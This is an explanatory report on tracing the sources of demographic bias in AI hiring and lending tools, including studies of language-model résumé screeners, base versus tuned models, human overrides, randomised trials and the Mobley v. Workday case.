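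Most of these preferences are small. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest racial gap, gave both applicants the same answer in 85 per cent of pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is close to that of human employers in percentage points, but much smaller in relative terms. Because it called back 91 per cent of applicants, White applicants got only about 2 per cent more callbacks than Black ones, compared with 50 per cent more from human employers in Boston and Chicago.

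Gao and colleagues describe a reversal across generations of models, but they include only one model from the older generation. The results for one newer model, GPT-oss-120b, also look odd. It approved 13 per cent of applicants in the race test and 45 per cent in the gender test, although both used the same postings, so its setup may have changed between the tests.

### Do other studies agree?

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a Japanese study by Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, also found that models scored women higher than men, by an average of 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers had a language model convert 60 real American résumés into the standard Japanese format, then gave each one 12 male and 12 female first names in turn. Five models, prompted in Japanese, scored the applicants for jobs in finance and health care.

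The two studies found the preference in different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no gender gap in the American test but a clear one in Japanese, where its effect size was 0.31 (the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences). Llama 3.3 70B favoured women in the American test but had an effect size of only 0.07 in Japanese, which was not significant. The size of a preference therefore seems to depend on the task and language as well as the model.

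Iso and colleagues had twelve models score how well résumés matched jobs in 40 occupations. They found no clear gender or racial bias in any of the GPT models they tested, including GPT-3.5-turbo. Their analysis used a form of regression that sets weak effects to exactly zero, so it could easily have missed a gap of 2 points. The finding therefore may not contradict Gao and colleagues' main result, though it appears to. The first Llama model favoured women in gender-balanced occupations, which complicates the idea that early models favoured men. However, that model could barely tell suitable applicants from unsuitable ones, so its preferences may mean little.

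Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRE*, had models rank a man's résumé against a woman's. Two Claude 3.5 models ranked men higher on average, while GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 ranked women higher. This is weaker evidence than a correspondence test because the two résumés came from different people. The figures also contain a mistake, since the average ranks of the two sexes should add up to 3, but GPT-4o's are 1.50 and 1.15.

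The most recent study, *Can AI Judge You?* by Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), reports little or no name bias in four models, whether the names signalled race or Indian caste. It used 210 résumés, which may be too few to detect gaps of about half a point, the size of many in the table.

### Does a reversed preference come from later training?

Developers first pretrain a language model on huge amounts of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but is poor at following instructions. Developers then train it to be an assistant, using examples of good answers and often people's ratings of its responses. Researchers call this later stage post-training, tuning or alignment.

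Gao and colleagues suggest, without having tested any base models, that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced a pro-White pattern in its pretraining text and that later training pushed newer models the other way. The reasoning is that people wrote the text in a society where employers favour White applicants, so a model that favours Black applicants must have learned to do so after pretraining. Several other explanations are possible.

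A model trained on internet text learns from job advertisements, novels, arguments about discrimination and advice to employers on increasing diversity, not from a record of hiring decisions. It could therefore learn to prefer Black or female applicants even though real employers behave differently.

The prompt could also matter. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite work by B. Gao and E. Kreiss in which small changes to a prompt often shifted or reversed a model's gender bias. All the models in the American test received the same prompt, so its wording alone can't explain the differences between them. But the phrase "hiring manager" might have different associations in different models.

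Another study that Hoffstedde and colleagues cite found that job advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and that ChatGPT repeated this gendered framing when it assessed applicants. An auditor can test whether the wording affects assessments by running the same names and résumés with a rewritten advertisement.

Names can suggest age, class or region as well as race and sex. Bone and colleagues used about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, so one unusual name is unlikely to have driven the results. Using many names doesn't help if most of the names in a group share the same association with, say, poverty.

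When Hoffstedde and colleagues removed the names, the preference for women almost disappeared, and they concluded that names were the main channel for it. This test was weak because the résumés in each pair differed only in the name, so without it the two prompts were identical and no real gap was possible. On a real résumé, a women's college or a sports club could still reveal the applicant's sex. The test did show that the scores were noisy. In 17 per cent of these comparisons, a model gave two different scores to the same prompt, although the researchers had chosen the setting meant to prevent this.

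### Comparing base and tuned models

Two 2026 studies tested the training explanation directly by giving the same applicants to base models and their tuned versions. Each study used ten pairs of models.

Wang and colleagues generated résumés for 177 occupations and stated each applicant's gender, race and disability status outright. Each model made 70,800 choices between two applicants. The researchers then estimated how much each fact about an applicant affected the choice. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 0.1 means the odds of being chosen rise by about 10 per cent. The last two columns show each effect divided by the effect of one more year of education, which was 0.021 in base models and 0.097 in tuned ones.

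| Applicant | Base | Tuned | Base, in years of education | Tuned, in years of education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | +0.026 | +0.126 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Black rather than White | +0.019 | +0.096 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled rather than not | −0.035 | −0.087 | −1.6 | −0.9 |

Going by the second and third columns, tuning multiplied the preferences for women and for Black applicants by about five, so tuning accounts for four fifths of the tuned models' preference for women. That preference is still modest. A tuned model would choose a woman over an equally qualified man about 53 times in 100.

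The last two columns show a different pattern. Base models responded weakly to everything, including qualifications, and their choices were close to random. Tuning also made them respond far more strongly to education, experience, grades and skills. Relative to a year of education, being a woman counted barely more after tuning than before, and being disabled counted less.

Both descriptions are correct. An employer who wants to know how many more women the tuned model would select should use the first, and someone asking whether tuning made the model rate women higher *relative to merit* should use the second.

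Tuning seems to have added a general preference for women on top of the base models' existing preferences, rather than just amplifying them. In base models, the preference for women ranged from about zero in the occupations with the fewest women to 0.05 in those with the most, as one would expect if the models had absorbed stereotypes about jobs. Multiplying those preferences by four or five would have widened the gap to more than 0.2. In tuned models, the preference instead ranged from about 0.11 to 0.15.

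Bone and colleagues used names instead of stated identities, and their results give the training explanation less support. The models chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, and the researchers changed one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, sex and age. Seven of the ten base models already favoured women. Five favoured Black applicants and three favoured White ones.

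Tuning raised the selection rate of Black applicants by 1.5 points on average, but almost all of the increase came from two models in which tuning mostly removed a bias towards White applicants. Gemma 3 went from favouring White applicants by 7.1 points to nearly no preference, and Granite 4 went from favouring them by 6.5 points to slightly favouring Black applicants. Tuning also shifted selection towards women by 1.1 points on average, or 0.5 points without one of the models.

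For age, by contrast, eight of the ten models became harsher on applicants over 40 after tuning, and the average penalty grew by 3.6 points. It's hard to see this increase as an overcorrection for past discrimination. Along with the larger disability penalty that Wang and colleagues found, it shows that later training can also work against groups the law protects.

Bone and colleagues could trace the preferences through each stage of training for one model, OLMo 3, because its developer publishes the intermediate versions. The figures are gaps in percentage points, and a plus sign means the gap is in favour of the group named.

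| Group | Base model | After training on example answers | After training on preferred answers | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | +2.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Women | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.3 | +2.4 |
| Over 40 | −5.1 | −10.1 | −9.4 | −9.3 |

Guessing the origin of this model's biases from their direction alone would have given the wrong answer. The model favoured Black applicants before any tuning and lost that preference in the first stage of later training, which also doubled the age penalty. Its preference for women was there from the start and hardly changed. This is only one model, and biases in others may have developed differently.

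The two studies may disagree about race and gender because they signalled these traits differently. A résumé that states "Black or African American" may resemble the discussions of discrimination in a model's later training data more closely than a résumé with the name Jamal. Wang and colleagues found some support for a link with such data. In the safety portion of OLMo 3's tuning examples, conversations arguing for equal treatment of disabled people were 34 per cent rarer than those about gender and 40 per cent rarer than those about race, and disabled people were the group that tuning harmed. But three groups are too few to establish a pattern. Giving the same models both kinds of résumé would test the explanation better.

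### Swapping the tuning data

Comparing the base and tuned versions of a model shows how much a preference changed during tuning, but not whether the tuning data caused the change. The data may only have brought out something the base model had already learned. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) found a way to separate these possibilities for 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

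Researchers took two base models, OLMo and T5, whose tuned versions had different biases. They tuned each one on its own tuning data and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. Models tuned on the same data should have similar biases if the biases came from that data, while models with the same base should have similar biases if they came from pretraining.

The base model mattered more than the tuning data. The researchers used a score that runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group are more like each other than like outsiders. The score was 0.10 when they grouped the models by base and 0.03 when they grouped them by tuning data. Both scores are low, so neither grouping separated the models clearly, but only the first was statistically significant. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned showed the same pattern.

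Tuning can still have a large effect. On a test of logical reasoning, one of the biases was close to zero in both base models, then moved strongly in one direction in the original tuned OLMo and in the other in the tuned T5. When the researchers swapped the tuning data, most of the models kept the direction associated with their base. So a bias that barely appears before tuning can still depend on what the model learned in pretraining. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a similar pattern in stereotypes about expertise. Tuning raised the level of expertise in models' answers but left the order of demographic groups largely unchanged.

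The method would transfer easily to hiring, although cognitive biases may not behave like preferences between job applicants. The experiment also used two fairly old models that differ in architecture. Suppose model A favours women by 4 points after tuning and model B has no preference. Researchers could tune each base model on the other's tuning data and repeat the correspondence test. If A still favours women by 4 points and B still has no preference, the difference comes from the base models. If B now favours women by 4 points and A has no preference, it comes from the tuning data. If both favour women by 2 points, both sources contribute. Given Wang and colleagues' figures, the researchers should also report how strongly each version responds to qualifications.

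This experiment requires the base model and the tuning data, which developers seldom release, so an employer can't run it on most commercial models. The employer can still run the same correspondence test on models from several vendors. Kline, Rose and Walters found that discrimination varied widely between firms, as one would expect if each firm had its own habits. If models from unrelated vendors share a preference, a common source, such as similar training data or methods, is more likely.

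Bone and colleagues found that tuning made models' demographic preferences more alike, but increased their agreement about qualifications much more. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models usually passed over rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. Among the tuned models, this share was 20.1 per cent for applicants over 40 and 14.5 per cent for younger ones.

### Preferences that hiring records can't explain

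Some of a model's preferences could hardly have come from an employer's past decisions, such as a preference based on an applicant's place in the prompt. When Roy and colleagues asked models to compare résumés two at a time, the order significantly changed which one the models chose. The form of the question also matters, since numerical scores were generally better than pass or fail at picking up differences in qualifications.

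Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of résumé order across their 20 tuned models. The studies may not conflict, because if some models favored the first résumé and others the second, these effects would offset each other in the average.

Position bias may be worse in long lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which was not about hiring, most models favoured early options when choosing from 160. They still did so when the researchers reversed the numbering so that the first option had the highest number, which suggests that the bias came from position in the list rather than a preference for low numbers. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in lists of job candidates, and notes that asking several times with the list shuffled can reduce it.

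A model's preference for applicants listed early is neutral between groups only if the order of the list is neutral. If an employer's software puts referrals from current staff at the top, and most of those staff are men, the model will tend to favour men even without responding to anyone's sex. Correspondence tests usually shuffle or balance the order, which is right for measuring the effect of a name but removes the effect of the employer's ordering. An auditor should also run the model on applicants in the order the employer uses, then shuffle them and check whether the gap between groups shrinks.

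Models also tend to prefer text written by a model. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. They had several models rewrite the opening summary from the facts in the rest of the résumé, then asked each model to choose between its own version and the original. After adjusting for writing quality, they measured a bias of 67 to 82 per cent in the major models. This figure is how often a model chose its own version minus how often it chose the original, so 82 per cent means it chose its own about 91 times in 100.

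Only some of these results fit Xu and colleagues' term, self-preference. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own text to that of other models, by 69 per cent against Llama 3.3 and 28 per cent against GPT-4o, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had no consistent preference for their own. Their preference for their own summaries over human ones looks more like a general preference for machine-written prose. The models may also have been responding to something that the measures of writing quality missed.

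The employer's old decisions can't have caused the screener's preference for text written by the same model, since the summaries described the same people and the original résumés predate the tools. The preference came with the model, so the employer introduced it by choosing that model as its screener. In simulations of hiring in 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

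This can create a gap between groups if, for example, younger applicants use writing tools more than older ones. Changing the name on a résumé wouldn't reveal it, because both copies would have the same prose. An auditor could test for it by having one model rewrite every applicant's summary and checking whether the gap narrows.

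## Separating the tool from the way an organisation uses it

An employer can create a gap between groups even with a screener that treats everyone alike, for instance by letting recruiters ignore low scores when they like the applicant. A biased screener may do no harm if nobody reads its scores. Tests that examine only the scores miss both cases. To measure the effect of how a screener is used, an auditor has to know what people did after seeing the scores and what they would have done without them.

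### Three records for every case

For each application, Dana's bank should keep the score, the recommendation (flag or no flag) and the loan officer's final decision. It should also record the threshold and model version in use that day, whether the officer opened the score before deciding, and the reason for any override. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether an officer agreed with a flag or never saw it.

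Suppose the bank calculates a flag for every applicant but hides it from the officers in a random half of cases. Each half contains 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the tool flags them at the same rates as before. The figures for the officers are invented.

| Share refused | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| If officers always followed the tool | 50% | 25% | 25 |
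| Officers' decisions, flag shown | 50% | 19% | 31 |
| Officers' decisions, flag hidden | 45% | 25% | 20 |

When officers could see the flag, the gap was 6 points wider than the 25 points they would have produced by following every recommendation from the tool. Those 6 points are a use effect. The gap was also 11 points wider than when the flag was hidden, and this difference is the effect of introducing the flag at this bank. The vendor and the officers' union would cite different figures, with the vendor using the 6 points to blame the officers and the union using the 11 to blame the tool.

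If the bank chose the threshold, the 15 points that the threshold added to the gap also count as a use effect.

Group averages can hide many of the cases where officers overrule the tool, so finding them requires the case-by-case log. Officers refused exactly the share of group A that the tool recommended refusing, but they overruled it on 100 of the group's 1,000 people, lending to 50 it had flagged and refusing 50 it had not.

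### Comparing overrides

The auditor can also use the log to see who benefits from overrides. In the example, officers lent to 10 per cent of flagged applicants in group A (50 of 500) and 30 per cent in group B (75 of 250). The gap might reflect favouritism or worse scores among group A's flagged applicants, so the auditor should compare applicants with the same score.

Even then, officers may know things that the database lacks. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether simple rules could predict the bail rulings of each of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The study did not involve a risk tool. For each magistrate, they found the small decision trees that best fitted the rulings, then identified the rulings that all of those trees got wrong. These made up between 2 and 33 per cent of cases, depending on the magistrate.

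When the researchers read the hearing records for a sample of such rulings, they found an explanation for every one: a mistake in the data, charges in another county, or a detail of the case that the magistrate had mentioned but nobody had coded. These rulings would look arbitrary from the database alone. An auditor of overrides should therefore also read a sample of files from each group. If officers documented a reason for most overrides in group B but few in group A, they may be asking more questions about group B, which is itself a difference in treatment.

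If a score exaggerates one group's risk, staff who override it equally often for every group will pass the error on, so equal override rates aren't necessarily the goal either. Allegheny County's call screeners more than halved the racial gap that their score alone would have produced, whereas the hospital's doctors did little to offset the gap from their cost-based score.

### Before and after

The simplest on-off comparison is between decisions made before and after a tool was introduced. In 2002, for example, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The state hoped to divert the lowest-risk quarter of those bound for prison to alternatives such as probation. Judges saw the score but could ignore it.

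In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined how judges used risk scores in sentencing. The scores lengthened sentences for people rated high-risk and shortened them for people rated low-risk. But the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Age was part of the reason. Young people reoffend more, so the formula gives them higher scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Virginia's judges remained lenient with young defendants despite their scores. An auditor who examined only the formula would therefore have overestimated how much it widened the gap between young and old defendants. Data from the first year alone would also have led an auditor to overestimate how much judges relied on the formula.

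A before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time, such as a new sentencing policy, a different mix of cases or a change of staff. It helps to look also at cases that the tool didn't cover. If sentences for those cases changed in the same way, the tool probably wasn't the cause.

### Staggered introductions

Organisations often introduce software a few offices at a time, so the offices still waiting for it can serve as a comparison. Suppose Dana's bank gives the flag to its northern branches in January and its southern ones in July. Between autumn and spring, the gap in refusals rises from 20 to 31 points in the north and from 20 to 24 in the south, where officers don't have the flag yet. Something other than the flag seems to have added 4 points in both regions, so the flag would account for the remaining 7 in the north.

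That estimate assumes that the gap would have risen equally in both regions without the flag. The auditor can check whether the gaps in the two regions moved in parallel over the previous few years, though this wouldn't guarantee that they would have continued to do so. The assumption is likely to fail if the bank first introduced the flag in the branches where it was most worried about bad loans. Choosing the order at random would be better.

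The comparison gets harder after July, when the south has the flag too. If officers take months to start trusting the flag, its effect in the north will still be growing when the south starts using it, and a simple comparison will mix early and later effects. The auditor should compare each branch only with branches that haven't yet received the flag.

Comparing an officer who uses the tool with a colleague who doesn't is riskier still. Manchanda and colleagues matched similar bail cases and found that the rulings agreed in 76 per cent of matches when the same magistrate decided both cases, but in only about 55 per cent when different magistrates did. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or under. With differences that large, a comparison of a few officers on each side could easily show a gap that the tool didn't cause.

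### A randomised trial of pretrial scores

Randomising by case avoids this problem, because each decision-maker handles some cases with the tool and some without. A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, did this with the Public Safety Assessment. Staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only in even-numbered cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang, Greiner and colleagues, 2023) analysed nearly 1,900 first arrests from the experiment.

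Seeing the scores made little overall difference to the judge's bail decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. There were hints that it led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores, which may have widened an existing gap between the sexes. The researchers found no significant effect on racial differences.

That last result is limited by the trial's size. With about 950 cases in each arm, the difference in an outcome that affects a quarter of defendants has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. For a change in the gap between two groups of equal size, the margin is about 8 points, so the tool could have widened or narrowed a racial gap by several points without the trial detecting it.

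A finding of no effect may also mean either that the judge ignored the scores or that the judge already agreed with them. Because the court calculated scores even when it withheld them, an auditor can tell these apart by checking how often the judge's decisions matched the hidden recommendations. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, a later paper on the same trial, found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that following them mechanically would have been worse.

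Randomising by case can understate the tool's effect, because someone who sees flags on half of all applications may learn what the tool tends to flag and start applying it to the other half. Randomising whole offices prevents that but needs many offices. A trial inside one organisation also cannot show how another organisation, with a different threshold and different staff, would use the same tool.

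### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California depends on this kind of attribution, and nobody has run the trial. Workday sells software that thousands of employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, Mobley (2024) alleges that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that employers rejected him every time.

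Mobley attributes this to the tool, arguing that all applicants passed through Workday's automated screening, so it is reasonable to attribute "any systematic difference in the rate of successful applicants" to it. He suggests two ways this could have happened. The software could infer race or age from facts that correlate with them, such as his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, or the length of his work history. He also alleges that if the software detects that an employer disfavours members of a protected group, it will recommend them less often. He makes this second allegation "upon information and belief", meaning that he expects to find evidence for it but does not yet have it.

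A bias copied from employers would be inherited, so by Mobley's own account part of the source is outside Workday. Workday could still be at fault for building a tool that learns such biases.

Some rejections came very fast. In January 2022 he applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m. That is good evidence that no person read the application, but it doesn't show which software rejected it. An employer can set its own automatic filter, such as a question about licences or working hours, which would work just as quickly at night.

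A hundred rejections are also hard to interpret. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports figures the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness, which put applications through the platform in 2024 at more than 356 million and employers' offers at more than 27 million, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, fewer than one in 2,000 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. But for popular jobs the chance might be one in 50, and then about 13 per cent of them would be rejected every time, even without discrimination.

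The case survived anyway, because a plaintiff doesn't need proof at the start. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but let Mobley pursue a disparate impact claim, which covers neutral-looking practices that harm one group more than others. The court found that the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegation that the training data was biased, made this claim plausible.

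### Does the employers' role defeat a collective claim?

Mobley then asked to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join his age claim. Workday objected that employers decide whether to use its AI features, and that the effect of one feature would depend on who already worked at each company. Judge Rita Lin granted Mobley's request on 16 May in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).

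Lin treated Workday's recommendation system as a single policy. She reasoned that whether it disadvantages people over 40 is a question common to all of them, however much weight each employer gives its recommendations. If a policy causes harm overall, a lack of effect at some employers doesn't defeat the claim, just as a national company can face a claim over a promotion policy that did no harm in some regions.

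She limited the collective to people whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them, and only if the employer received that result or the system rejected them automatically. Applicants could not join if Workday's software only applied criteria that the employer had chosen alone, because it would then be no different from a spreadsheet that the employer sorted by age. The Unum rejection therefore counts only if Workday's AI caused it, rather than Unum's own filter.

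The order does not establish what caused any disparity. The standard at this stage is close to plausibility, and the only consequence is that people receive a notice. To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs will have to show a significant disparity, identify a practice and show that it caused the disparity. Lin wrote that common evidence could show how far any disparity comes from employers' preferences rather than Workday's algorithms, but left that question for later.

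In July 2025 she extended the collective to applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. Workday argued that HiredScore was separate and used different algorithms, but she left that question for the later stage too.

### The dispute in November 2026

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday, and in September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. BIN 1230 reports their allegation that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes. The company had told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare applicants' qualifications with those the employer asks for, and that it does not train them to use or identify race, age or disability. That wouldn't rule out a disparity, since a tool can respond to a graduation year without identifying age.

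On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse to certify the classes and to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. The arguments that follow are Workday's, and the court has not ruled on any of them.

Workday says the plaintiffs are challenging three features as if they were one. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider. Two companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them. Recruiters and managers at each employer then decide whom to reject. Workday adds that, for most of the people who joined the case, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

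It also disputes the plaintiffs' evidence on causation. It says their expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The plaintiffs' own declarations describe the same result, rejection or no reply, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

This last argument is a very poor on-off comparison. Most applications end in rejection or silence, with or without AI. The people who wrote the declarations had joined a lawsuit about being rejected, so they were unlikely to report successes at either kind of employer. Nobody compared them with applicants under 40, which would be necessary to show a disparity between the groups. If a tool halved older applicants' chances from 8 to 4 per cent, nearly all of them would still get a rejection or silence, whether or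 not the employer used it.

The argument does hurt the plaintiffs in one way, because if people report the same experience with employers that didn't use the features, a long run of rejections is poor evidence that the features caused it. That weakens the inference that allowed Mobley's case to proceed at an early stage, but it doesn't show that the features are neutral.

### What would make the comparison informative

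A useful comparison would need records for every applicant to a sample of vacancies, of any age, hired or not. For each application, the auditor would want the date, the applicant's qualifications and age, which of the tool's features were on and their settings, the score, whether a recruiter opened the application, and each later decision with its time. The invented figures below show the share of applicants who passed screening before and after some employers switched on one feature.

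| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers that switched it on, before | 20% | 16% | 4 |
| Employers that switched it on, after | 21% | 13% | 8 |
| Other employers, same earlier period | 18% | 15% | 3 |
| Other employers, same later period | 18% | 14% | 4 |

The gap grew by 4 points where employers switched the feature on and by 1 point elsewhere, so the feature's estimated effect is 3 points. But an employer might switch it on because applications are rising sharply, which could itself change how recruiters treat older people. The auditor should therefore choose comparison employers whose applications grew as quickly.

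The 3 points would still combine the effect of the feature with the effect of how recruiters used it. The record of who opened the scores helps separate the two. If the gap widened just as much at employers where recruiters never opened the scores and nothing rejected people automatically, the scores can't be the reason. If the scores differ by age among people with similar qualifications, the auditor can rerun the feature with the graduation dates removed, which tests the software with no recruiter involved.

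The three features Workday distinguishes each need their own comparison, because averaging their results could hide a harmful one if the other two are harmless. The comparison for Fetch also needs a different list of people, because the people it harms are past applicants whom it never brought up and who don't know they were passed over.

These records have been hard to obtain. In May 2025 Lin noted that Workday can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, the scores that Candidate Skills Match gave. She thought graduation years could often stand in for age. But a year later, according to CDF Labor Law (2026), the court held that Workday could not be forced to produce its customers' applicant data, because its contracts say the customers own it. The same ruling kept Workday's own bias tests from the plaintiffs. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California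 Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that the company's lawyers had curated the test data, which brought it under attorney-client privilege. The plaintiffs may therefore have to seek records from hundreds of employers. Workday can argue that the missing age data weakens their case, although its own contracts are part of the reason the data is missing.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

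### Who answers for the disparity

Anti-discrimination law doesn't always require anyone to identify the source of a disparity. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor test their automated hiring tools each year. Under the city's rules, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 12 per cent of one group and 16 per cent of the group with the highest rate, the ratio is 0.75, whether the disparity comes from the label, the training data or the cut-off.

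The rules count people as selected if they moved forward in the hiring process or if the tool put them in a particular class, so some ratios may include recruiters' choices while others don't. The required audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so they would not have tested the claim by Mobley's collective. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) cites an audit in which the New York State Comptroller called enforcement ineffective.

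Connecticut has gone further in making the source of bias irrelevant to an employer's liability. According to Mills, a provision of the state's Senate Bill 5 that took effect on 1 October 2026 bars employers from using an automated tool as a defence to a discrimination claim. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, but doesn't have to. Proving that the vendor's software caused the whole gap would not help an employer there in court, but knowing this would still help it decide whether to renew the contract.

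For vendors, the source of the bias matters more. The court in Mobley's case rejected the idea that Workday is an employment agency, but accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed over part of the job of choosing applicants to it. In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's employment law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she found a sufficient link to the state in the allegation that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from there.

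Federal agencies are unlikely to do the measuring. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley earlier in the case, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). That leaves the measuring to private plaintiffs, who can't switch the tool off for half of the applicants and have to ask the companies for the logs.

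## Choosing the fix that fits the source, and checking it

Knowing the source of a gap rules out most repairs. For each source, the table lists a repair that addresses it, a common repair that doesn't, and the sign that the source is still contributing to the gap once the tool is back in use.

| Source | Repair that acts on it | Common repair that misses it | Sign of failure after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
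| Real difference in the world | Help that changes the outcome, such as flexible repayments | A new label or model | Approved borrowers from one group still default more often |
| Distorted or incomplete records | A better measure of the target outcome, at least for a sample | More records of the same kind, or equal error rates on the old label | Scores match the label but not an independent measure |
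| Design choices | A different label, set of inputs or threshold | Deleting group membership and its proxies | People with equal scores still differ in the target outcome |
| Estimation error | More cases from the badly served group, or a model that suits it | Separate thresholds that equalise approvals | Predictions for one group stay inaccurate, or shift with each retraining |
| Use | New rules for overrides and settings | Replacing the model | The gap in recommendations shrinks but the gap in decisions doesn't |

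### Why the common repairs miss

Suppose group A really defaults more often than group B because its members have less savings. A new model can change how accurately the bank predicts that difference, but it can't reduce it. The bank could reduce it by adjusting stallholders' repayments to their takings. If the bank only lowers the approval threshold for group A, more of its members will get loans they can't repay.

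More data does not correct a distorted label, as Suresh and Guttag's hiring example showed. Baumann (2025) similarly argues in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that even a model that predicted recorded reoffending perfectly would reproduce any unevenness in whom the police catch.

Equalising error rates fails for the same reason. Take the case where 20 per cent of each group at Dana's bank would truly default, but impatient managers send an extra 100 of group A's 1,000 customers to collections. The bank builds a model with equal error rates. In both groups, the model flags 60 per cent of the people who go to collections and 10 per cent of those who don't.

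| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Went to collections, flagged | 180 of 300 | 120 of 200 |
| Did not go to collections, flagged | 70 of 700 | 80 of 800 |
| Everyone flagged | 25% | 20% |
| Would truly repay, flagged | 130 of 800 (16%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

The last row assumes the model flags 60 of the 100 extra customers, the same share as for other customers with a collections record. The model treats the groups alike according to the bank's records, but a reliable customer in group A is about 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as one in group B.

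Deleting group membership can remove the means of correcting a bad input. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of college applications that include letters from high school teachers. If teachers write cooler letters for minority pupils, a lukewarm letter for one of them may predict the same college grades as a warm letter for someone else. Only a model that has access to race can learn this and adjust for it. A model without it has to treat all lukewarm letters alike. (American law often restricts the use of race, though Kleinberg and colleagues think the legal position in this example is unclear.)

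Separate thresholds don't reduce estimation error because they don't change the scores. If the bank knows little about stallholders, it will approve more of them with a lower threshold, but it will still be poor at predicting which ones will repay.

Replacing the model leaves a use effect in place. If the bank's new model flags 30 per cent of each group, but loan officers go on lending to a tenth of flagged applicants in group A and three tenths in group B, they will still refuse 27 per cent of group A and 21 per cent of group B because of the flags.

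Baumann warns that organisations often respond to a disparity with a quick fix, which may reduce the measured gap for a while but leave its cause intact. Researchers can test what a fix does by creating the bias deliberately. Baumann's thesis includes a framework for generating artificial data with chosen biases, so that researchers can study each kind in isolation. They can also add a known bias to real records and see which fixes remove it.

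### Adding a known bias to admissions scores

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, did this with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each from 4 to 20. The researchers treated those scores as the truth, then made a biased label by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of *b* points each, plus some random noise. They varied *b* from 0 to 2.5.

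They trained models to predict the biased label from embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. These embeddings covered each applicant's résumé, essays, letters and transcripts. To measure a model's bias, they wrote a male and a female version of each application, as in a correspondence test, and compared the scores. Their theorem predicts the result:

bias of the model = bias when trained on the true scores + 2*b* × *d*

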